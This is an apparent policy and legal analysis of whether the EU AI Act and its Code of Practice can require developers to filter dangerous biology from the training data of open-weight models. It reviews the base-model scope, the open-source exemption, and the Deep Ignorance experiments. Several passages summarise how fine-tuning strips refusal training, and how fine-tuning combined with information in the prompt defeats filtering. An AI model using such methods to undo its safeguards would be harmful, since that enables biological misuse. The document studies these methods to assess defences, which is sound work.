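The Code requires developers to keep systemic risk acceptable but lets them choose how. For some models there may be only one way to do this, and the developer would then have to use it. This is most likely for open-weight models, because publishing the weights disables several of the safeguards in Measure 5.1.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | After the weights are public |
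| --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Remains, though an attacker can try to teach the model what is missing |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Anyone running a private copy can leave it out |
| Training the model to refuse | Remains until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Staging access | Ends with the release |
| Tools that help others reduce the risk | Still useful, if others adopt them |
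| Quantitative safety guarantees | Would probably not cover altered copies |
| Tools for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Altered copies need not take part |
| Other emerging mitigations | Depends on the method |

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered data, reaches the tier at which it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can vet its users, block dangerous answers and suspend anyone who keeps asking for them. The developer may then reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

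If the developer publishes the weights, it loses all of those controls and is left mainly with refusal training, which others can usually undo with modest fine-tuning. Measure 5.1 specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks and how the developer releases the model, so refusal training alone would not be robust enough. Measure 4.2 then prohibits the release. To publish the weights, the developer needs a safeguard that limits what the model knows or can easily relearn. Of the safeguards the Code names as examples, only filtering does this.

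The Code's rules of interpretation support the argument. Recital (i) calls for reading every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and recital (g) stresses precaution where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. Uncertainty about what a model will be able to do is greatest before pre-training, when the developer has to decide whether to filter.

This is a good argument, even though Measure 5.1 lists filtering only as an "example" of a safeguard. Its proponents need to show only that the other safeguards on the list don't work for a particular model and a particular kind of release, not that the measure requires every safeguard.

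### Where the argument is weaker

Filtering may not be the only method left, which weakens the argument that the duty can require it. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training (unlearning), or train the model in ways meant to make later tampering harder. Both would fit under the Code's category of other emerging mitigations, and recital (f) protects a developer that can show they work as well as filtering. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do. If they turn out to be much easier to undo than filtering, the argument becomes stronger, but a good new technique could make it obsolete.

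Filtering has to pass the same test. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing documents, and if that quickly restores the dangerous capability, the filter is not "sufficiently robust" either. In that case the Code would prohibit the open release whether or not the developer had filtered. The argument works only for models that are too dangerous to publish with refusal training alone but safe enough to publish after filtering.

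Proportionality further limits when filtering could be required. Under Article 56(2)(d), which myctrl.tools' *Article 56.2(d)* reproduces, the measures in a code of practice must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. A biological attack could be severe enough to justify an expensive safeguard even if its probability is low. But a filter that made the model much less useful to medical researchers would be hard to justify if the unfiltered model added little to what a search engine provides.

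Developers may also argue that an equally capable model is already available for download, so theirs adds almost no risk. The Code has an exemption based on this reasoning for security. A signatory need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. There is no such exemption for safety mitigations, but the Code mentions the capabilities of other models on the market as useful information for analysing risk, so a developer could still raise the argument when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office should be wary of this argument, since developers could use each new release to justify the next.

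A more serious problem is that the strongest premises come from a voluntary code. The prohibition on proceeding with unacceptable risk and the explicit reference to fine-tuning attacks appear in the Code but not in Article 55. Under Article 55(2), quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard may show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Such a provider could accept that it must mitigate systemic risk but deny that it must reach the Code's level of acceptable risk.

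The European Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to show how their own measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. A company that published a model able to help with biological weapons, protected only by refusal training, would have an obvious gap. Recital 110 would also count against the company, because it treats removable guardrails and release strategy as relevant to the risk. The Commission could reasonably argue that refusal training alone is inadequate under Article 55 itself, but no court has ruled on the point, and the case would be clearly weaker than one against a signatory.

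Finally, the developer can keep the weights private. Measure 4.2 lists restricting or withholding a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, so a developer that doesn't want to filter can offer the model through its own servers with monitoring and access controls. Even on the reading most favourable to a filtering requirement, the Code only makes filtering, or something equally effective, a condition for publishing the weights of certain very capable models, and doesn't require it for models that stay on the developer's servers.

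Timing limits this choice somewhat, because a developer must filter the data before training but can decide whether to publish the weights months afterwards. If it trains on everything and then finds that the model is too dangerous to publish, it must keep the model private, find another safeguard that works or pay for a new pre-training run. The guidelines excuse some providers from retraining their models or making them unlearn material, but only for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the passage mainly concerns copyright and the public summary. A company planning an open release today would be unwise to rely on similar leniency.

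## Whether a base model falls outside the Act

Every duty described so far applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A developer could argue that a base model is only raw material, and that the Act regulates the products other people make from it. If so, a company could publish an unfiltered base model without having to document it, adopt a copyright policy or assess its risks.

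### The definition

Besides generality and competence at many tasks, Article 3(63) requires that a model can be integrated into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition includes models trained "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the right answers come from the text itself, as they do in pre-training, and the definition doesn't require any later stage of training. A base model's role as an ingredient in other products doesn't take it outside the definition, because the definition requires that a model be suitable for integration.

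This wording is still current. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3, but not this definition or the research exclusions, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

A large base model very likely meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general and competent. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 mentions fine-tuning general-purpose models into new models, which makes sense only if the original model was already general-purpose. The developer's best textual argument against this reading is that the definition requires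 a model to perform tasks "competently", and a base model that continues a question instead of answering it does not. But the definition is about what a model is capable of, and with the right prompt a large base model can translate, summarise and write working code.

The Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus certain kinds of output doesn't include post-training either. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources, which describes a base model quite well. The Commission considers such a model likely to be a general-purpose model.

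The exceptions to the criterion are for narrow models, such as one that only repairs damaged images. By contrast, a base model trained on general web text can do many things but is awkward to steer.

Some small base models fall below the threshold. The Commission made this more likely in its final guidelines by raising the threshold tenfold, from the 10^22 FLOP in its earlier proposal to 10^23, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its original reference models purely for research, and that it did not consider these representative of the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models that used enough compute to meet the new threshold,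 and another 126 that might have.

### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission would not assess a base model on its own, even if the model were too crude to fall under the Act by itself. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers constantly merge weights, compress models and train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

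Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the original provider's own further training never creates a new model. A company that uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training therefore still has one model.

A company that publishes both the base and chat versions of an upper-tier model has to assess and mitigate the risks of both, and it can't cite the chat version's refusals as a safeguard for the base version. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Measure 7.1 of the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to describe the versions they make available and how those versions differ in their risks and mitigations.

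However, the guidelines require mitigation throughout the model's lifecycle, which strictly speaking begins when the pre-training run starts. Developers do most of their filtering before then, so they could argue that choices about the data come too early to count.

This is not a good argument. The guidelines use the same lifecycle language for the copyright policy, yet the copyright duty clearly covers web crawling, which also happens before the training run. The decision to start the run on unfiltered data also falls within the lifecycle, so a provider that must mitigate risks from that point on needs to have considered the data by then. Developers also make data choices after the run has started. Many change the mix of documents towards the end of pre-training, and all of them choose new data for fine-tuning.

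Article 2(8) of the Act provides a better argument. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market. Under Recital 97, model providers' duties likewise start once the model is on the market. The Commission's view that mitigation starts with pre-training is hard to reconcile with this. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of pre-training or only part of it.

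If Article 2(8) covers the whole of pre-training, the AI Office probably couldn't order a developer to filter its data during training. But it could still examine the model after release, when the provider would have to show that it had mitigated the risks of the model it had trained. A provider that had skipped filtering could then have to pay for a new pre-training run. So the dispute over Article 2(8) has much more effect on when the AI Office can step in than on what the provider has to achieve.

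At least one duty applies before release, because the provider of an upper-tier model normally has to notify the Commission before pre-training. According to paragraph 31 of the guidelines, companies can estimate training compute beforehand because they plan large runs and reserve the compute in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they should monitor their compute use in case the model later crosses that threshold.

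The notification for the 400-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would state the estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and how the company arrived at it, but would not have to describe the training data. The AI Office would therefore learn that a very large model is coming while filtering is still easy, but not whether the company intends to filter. It would have to find that out through the informal cooperation during training that the guidelines encourage.

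### Base models on and off the market

Whether the Act covers a base model usually depends on whether its developer has placed it on the market. Article 3(9) defines this as first making the model available on the Union market, and Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge.

A base model that a company uses only for in-house experiments is not on the market. The definition in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the European Commission treats an in-house model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. An insurer that developed its own base model and used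 it to sort claims would probably meet both conditions.

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, examines two ways to bring more internal uses under the Act. The first is to interpret "commercial activity" as any business-related context, as EU product guidance does, so that it covers using a model in one's own business. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would nearly erase the Act's distinction between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The second relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies generally need to do this to get much use out of a model, for instance by connecting it to tools so that it can write and run code. The second reading is more persuasive, though it fits poorly with the sentence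 in the same recital that exempts purely internal processes.

The hardest case is a large base model that a company keeps private and uses to train a smaller model for sale. This use could well count as an internal process essential for providing a product, in which case the Act covers the private model too. If it doesn't, the rules have a gap, because the smaller model's compute total includes the compute used to generate non-public training data but not the compute used to train the large model.

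The Act covers a base model used only in the provider's own chatbot. The Commission's examples include a model integrated into a chatbot that people in the Union can use through a website, even though customers never get the weights or direct access to the model. Supplying only the chat version doesn't exempt the company, because the base and chat versions are the same model under the lifecycle rule.

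The first upload of a model to a public repository for direct download on the Union market is also on the list. The provider is the developer that uploaded the model, not the company that hosts the repository, and it makes no difference that the download is free. The exemption for free and open-source licences removes some duties, but it applies only to models that the Act covers.

The uncertainty is about non-profit developers. A company that publishes a base model to attract customers to its paid services is clearly engaged in a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, non-profits may be as well, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply the product and what they intend. A university group that uploads a single model alongside a paper has a decent case for being outside the Act, and a much stronger one than a foundation that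 releases a new base model every few months for companies to build on.

A developer outside the EU can also supply its model to another company while excluding the EU market in a "clear and unequivocal" way. If that company still builds the model into a product for the EU, it becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties for training data it had no part in choosing.

**A research-only licence does not by itself exclude a base model from the Act.** Article 2(6) excludes models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". The exclusion depends on the developer's purpose, whereas the licence restricts what recipients may do. If a company trained a base model for its products and then published it under such a licence, research was not its sole purpose, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Recital 25 describes the exclusion in the same narrow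 terms and adds that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

Recital 109 is looser than the exception in the article and seems to exempt anyone who develops or uses a model for scientific research. But Pistillo correctly argues that, under EU law, a recital can't widen an exception in an article.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats controlled, laboratory-scale experiments differently from research aimed at developing a product. Small base models that researchers trained with and without a filter, only to measure the filter's effect, would pass this test fairly easily. A leading company's largest base model would fail if the company also sells a chat version. Scale is an imperfect guide, though, and Pistillo gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of pure science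 on an enormous scale.

It is less clear whether the research exclusion still applies when researchers publish a model they built solely for science. Pistillo cites a 2023 article by Hacker and colleagues, who argue that it probably ends with any public release. That seems too strict, since researchers share models so that others can check their results, but a developer of a very capable model would take a considerable risk by relying on the exclusion. A developer who chooses a research-only licence could also have more duties than under an ordinary open-source licence, because a research-only licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

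### When someone else fine-tunes the model

People who download a base model usually modify it, and the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission considers them providers only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

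Most fine-tuning is nowhere near this. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out dangerous biology, and someone else fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of the missing material. These are the amounts from a published experiment. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so only the tokens matter:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%

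To reach a third, the fine-tuner would need about 183 billion tokens, some 600 times as many.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the upper-tier threshold.

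Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute.

Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat someone who restored a filtered model's knowledge of pathogens as the provider of the modified model. It would have a better case than against someone who had only removed the refusals from an unfiltered model, because teaching a model new biology changes its capabilities, while removing refusals mostly exposes what it could already do. But both might significantly change the systemic risk, and the guidelines give modifiers little warning that changes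 that take so little compute could make them providers. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home for private use doesn't place it on the market, and so isn't a provider in any case.

If a modifier changes a model enough to count as a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

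If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains the only model provider, though it doesn't have to document every fine-tune that others make. The Commission shifts responsibility after a large modification because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how it will change the systemic risk. The guidelines don't state the converse, but it follows fairly naturally that the provider of an upper-tier model is expected to foresee cheap and common modifications. The Code's reference to fine-tuning attacks in Measure 5.1 supports this reading for signatories. If the original model is in the lower tier, no one has a duty under Chapter V to mitigate the risk that a small fine-tune creates.

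When someone fine-tunes a model through the original provider's interface, it is unclear who counts as the modifier. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the original provider could count as the modifier.

Exempting base models would also make little sense under the Commission's one-third criterion. A company that downloads a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens and turns it into a chatbot with 10 billion tokens of example conversations uses about 0.07% of the original compute, so it is normally the provider of an AI system but not of the model. If the base model's developer were exempt too, a chatbot with millions of users could run on a general-purpose model that had no provider, and no one would have to publish a summary of the model's training data or mitigate its systemic risks.

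## What the open-source exemption covers

The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but it has no exemption for base models. Article 53(2) removes two of the four duties in Article 53(1), and Article 54(6) removes the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk. The table combines the European Commission's current text of Article 53 with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, and adds the duties for systemic-risk models for comparison.

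| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Open-source, systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
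| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities, Article 53(3) | Applies | Applies |
| Authorised representative for providers outside the EU, Article 54 | Lifted | Applies |
| Notification, testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security, Articles 52 and 55 | Does not apply to this tier | Applies |

The duties in the last row do not apply to a lower-tier model, whether it is open or stays on its developer's servers.

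The exemption from appointing an authorised representative removes a check on whether providers comply. Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the representative's tasks, which include verifying that the provider has met all its obligations under Article 53. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. A developer in California that publishes a small open-source model therefore still needs a copyright policy, which the AI Office can enforce, but no representative in the EU has to verify that the policy exists.

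Likewise, Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* shows that the Code's transparency measures don't apply to exempt models. The copyright chapter does apply, and its final version added a small requirement for open-source developers. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, they must warn users in the model's documentation against infringing copyright, but the warning doesn't change the licence.

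People sometimes confuse this exemption with a broader one for AI systems. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four open-source provisions in the Act, including Article 2(12), which exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules. A free, open-source program that sorts holiday photos is therefore largely exempt, but an open-source general-purpose model is still subject to the Act.

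### Which licences qualify

Article 53(2) requires a "free and open-source licence" under which people may access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Act doesn't define "open-source", as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out, so the European Commission had some freedom to interpret it. Under its guidelines, a licence that withholds any one of the four rights doesn't qualify.

| Licence term | Compatible with the exemption? |
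| --- | --- |
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users who pass on altered versions must use comparable terms | Yes |
| Users must verify who they are before downloading | Yes, if the check is reasonable and doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| No use in applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the ban is specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria |
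| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
| Certain commercial uses need a separate licence | No |

The ban on user thresholds excludes some well-known models from the exemption. Meta's licences for Llama 2, 3 and 4 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Few companies are that large, but the clause still disqualifies the licence, so the developer must provide the full documentation to even the smallest start-up that builds on the model.

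A model whose licence has a user threshold is open-weight but not legally open-source. Anyone can download it, run it at home and fine-tune it, so for most practical purposes, including misuse, it is as open as an open-source model. Under Articles 53 and 54, however, its provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

The guidelines are harder to interpret on safety restrictions. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those ensuring attribution and comparable terms for redistribution, while paragraph 84 allows restrictions for safety. The only sensible way to reconcile them is to treat paragraph 84 as an exception. A licence could then forbid using the model to develop biological weapons, but forbidding all use in biology would probably be disproportionate. The Commission's definition of open source is therefore looser than the one programmers usually use, since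 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, rejects licences that rule out particular fields of use.

A developer that has filtered dangerous virology out of its training data might also want its licence to forbid anyone from training the model on that material. It is unclear whether the model would still qualify for the exemption, because paragraph 84 refers to restricting "usage", while paragraph 81 requires that everyone be free to modify the model without restrictions. Forbidding dangerous uses of a modified model would put the exemption at less risk than forbidding the modification itself.

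None of these licence terms offers much protection against a determined attacker, because someone who wants to build a weapon won't worry about breaching a licence. Checking users' identities at download doesn't help for long either, because the licence must let anyone who passes the check give copies to others.

### Money and public information

The condition that the developer must not monetise the model appears in Recital 103 of the Act's preamble, but not in Article 53(2). Under the recital, the exemption doesn't cover components provided "against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other services. The Court of Justice would probably still accept this condition, because it generally interprets exceptions narrowly.

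In its guidelines, the European Commission counts paid support for a free model as monetisation only if users must buy it or the model won't work without it. This is more generous than a literal reading of the recital, which could exclude any company that sells such support, as many open-source businesses do to make money. A company can also offer optional services, plug-ins and even premium versions without losing the exemption, as long as the model itself remains free to use. A model does not qualify if its licence is free for academics but not for businesses, or if people can get it only through a website with paid advertising.

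The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital allows developers to collect it to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines mention only security. A developer would therefore lose the exemption by requiring an email address for a marketing list before download, but not by collecting the address purely to screen users for safety reasons. Neither text counts transactions between microenterprises (very small firms) as monetisation.

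The guidelines don't specify whether the exemption covers a closed, paid version of an open model. If a company publishes its base model under a qualifying licence and sells a better chat version that it keeps on its own servers, both are versions of one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule. The paid version doesn't remove the exemption for the free one, but the exemption probably doesn't cover the paid version, whose weights are secret. A cautious company would document the paid version in full, and most of that documentation would also cover the base model's training data.

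Finally, the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must all be public, so a company that releases only the weights doesn't qualify, even under a permissive licence. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into other products.

### What openness reveals about the training data

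The exemption exists partly because open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*. The recital also treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, which implies that requiring documentation as well would add little.

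This reasoning holds for most of the information that downstream companies would otherwise receive. Annex XII lists, among other things, the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. An open-source developer has to publish most of this anyway, which makes it available to everyone, including researchers who would never have received the private version.

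The last item in Annex XII is the type and provenance of the training data and the methods of curating it. Openness is a poor substitute for this documentation, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents were removed from its training data. Recital 104 acknowledges that an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set", and for that reason keeps the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary.

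But the two remaining duties are poorly suited to safety filtering. The copyright policy concerns opted-out works, and the summary template covers only general measures against illegal content. A description of how a developer screened for lawful but dangerous science would have belonged in the technical documentation, but Article 53(2) lifts the duty to produce it. Recital 104's reasoning for keeping the summary is also a good reason to keep the data section of that documentation, and it is hard to see why legislators kept only the summary.

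Public weights partly make up for the loss. Researchers can test a published model on virology questions, or remove its refusals first to measure how much virology it has learned. Such tests may well be better evidence of how dangerous a model is than the developer's own account of its filter. They are much less useful for explaining a result, because a model may do badly either because of a filter or because it is too small to have learned the subject. The tests also don't show how many harmless papers the filter removed, or how another developer could build the same filter.

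### The consequence for filtering

The exemption removes the duty to tell the authorities what filtering of the training data took place. None of the duties it removes required the data to be filtered.

Suppose three developers apply the same filter for dangerous biology. Two each train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP per model and puts both models in the lower tier. The third trains the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

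- The first developer publishes its small model under a qualifying licence. It doesn't have to describe the filter to the AI Office or to the companies that use the model.
- The second publishes its small model for research use only. If the Act applies to the model at all, the developer must describe how it curated the data.
- The third uses the same licence as the first, but its model is in the upper tier. It must describe its curation and also mitigate systemic risk, so the whole argument about whether Article 55 can require filtering applies to it.

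If the first developer had filtered nothing, its legal position would be the same. The AI Office could still ask about its data, since its duty to cooperate remains, but the developer might have no records to hand over.

Keeping records would still be sensible, because the European Commission can later designate a lower-tier model as having systemic risk, which ends the exemption. The developer would then have to document a data pipeline that it may have built years earlier, possibly with staff who have since left.

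### How the Code treats published weights

The Act does not exempt open models in the upper tier from any of its requirements, but the European Commission's Code of Practice relaxes its security rules for them. Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft, with measures such as encryption, a register of every copy and background checks on staff. This commitment ends when they securely delete the weights or publish them for download, since anyone can obtain published weights without stealing them.

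The concession begins only on release, so a developer must guard the weights throughout training and testing, when a thief could otherwise publish a version that testers had not yet found safe. In the Code's glossary, "model" can refer to particular versions, depending on the context, so a company that publishes one version and keeps another, such as one without refusal training, should probably continue to protect the weights it kept. Because the Code is voluntary, it can't end the statutory cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) and only describes how signatories can show that they comply.

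The safety commitment has no such end date. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit the way they distribute the model, and Appendix 3.3 requires them to consider how likely those safeguards are to become less effective. This is hard to meet for a published model, because attackers can keep trying new techniques on the same weights indefinitely and the developer can't update other people's copies.

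Some of the Code's other tools also work less well once the weights are public. Measure 4.2 mentions adjusting licences as a way to restrict a risky model. A developer in the upper tier has no exemption to lose by doing this, but the people it most needs to stop are the least likely to obey the licence. The same measure mentions withdrawing or recalling a model. A developer can delete its own download page, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

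The developer must also keep monitoring the model after release. The Code suggests checking software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, although private copies leave few traces there. If someone shows that a cheap fine-tune restores the knowledge that a filter removed, the developer may have to update its report to the AI Office, because its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. By then, the developer can mostly just warn people and improve its next model.

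EU legislators took a similar view of open releases in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12 of the amendment, corrective measures after a safeguard fails must be reasonable given how the supplier released the system, for example as open source. The recital makes no such allowance for preventive measures, such as data cleaning. A supplier that can do little after release therefore has more reason to get its preventive measures right, at least for the two kinds of material the ban covers.

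## Experiments on filtering out dangerous knowledge

How far Article 55 can require filtering depends partly on how well filtering works and how easily someone can undo it. Researchers usually test this by training one model from scratch on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing them. Few groups have published such experiments. Stella Biderman, who co-authored the best-known study, told Fortune (2025) that the work is too expensive and slow for most academics and non-profits. Companies can afford it, but she said they reveal little about their pre-training because of competition and copyright.

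### A keyword list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public filtering experiment on a language model. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a model that knew very little about the biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal.

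Their filter started from 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had collected as examples of risky biology. A language model went through about 15,000 of them and extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. It then checked that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped any term that occurred mostly in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

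The pipeline searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them (91.58% of the pre-training documents) went straight into the training data. The rest could go to a classifier, and the pipeline removed those that scored above a cut-off. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The "strong filter" omits the classifier and removes every document that contains two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that happen to contain two listed terms. With the classifier and a lenient cut-off, the pipeline removed 0.94%, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

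On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the risky ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share must be much higher on web text, where risky documents are far rarer. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones.

They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens with more science and instruction-style text. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the second stage. A "weak" filter used only the keyword list in the first stage and added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

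### What filtering costs

Building the two-step filter and running it on both stages took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP it took to train one model. Using the classifier only in the last stage reduced this to 0.61%. About 70% of the 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP went to one-off work, such as generating labelled examples for the classifier.

Filtering should take a much smaller percentage of training compute for a large model, because the compute it needs depends on the amount of text and not on the number of parameters. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier examples ran the same filter over its 15 trillion tokens, and the keyword list flagged a similar share of documents. Filtering would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.006% of the compute for training. A leading developer would probably want a better classifier, but even if building and running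 it took a hundred times as much compute, filtering would still take less than 1% of the compute for training.

So a developer can't plausibly argue that filtering takes too much computing power. A better argument is that losing tens of millions of harmless documents could make the model worse at medicine or biology.

### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about what they call "biothreat proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. One question is about why large viruses are difficult to modify in the laboratory.

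The original test is seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text, so the researchers removed those questions. They also built a second test, in which they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately instead of showing it all four options together.

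| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice (868 questions) | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Biothreat proxy, answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | Differs by test |

When answers were scored separately, the filtered model did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which filtering would not remove, but the model could also have learned some of the biology from documents the filter missed.

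The filtered model scored half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered one on four tests of general ability. This is probably noise, since the three other filtered models in the same comparison scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. But the tests contain little advanced biology, so scores would barely change even if filtering had made the model much less useful to a virologist.

The unfiltered model didn't know much about dangerous biology either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. A computing contract worth $476,000, a small sum by industry standards, covered all the pre-training runs.

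### How much fine-tuning the filter withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

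The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' performance on the biothreat questions. This matters because companies often fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes. A company that adapts a filtered model for customer service, for example, is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

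In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is not much, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable data.

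O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker could be getting the data. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, since it includes writing test questions and covers other subjects. Nobody has measured how much expert work an attacker would need, which is a large gap in the case for filtering.

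### Information in the prompt

Filtering keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use them if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore be able to look up much of what it never learned.

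Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the dangerous information was in the prompt, because it made models worse at using that information. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt. Since the Code of Practice requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, a signatory that relies on filtering would have to address this result.

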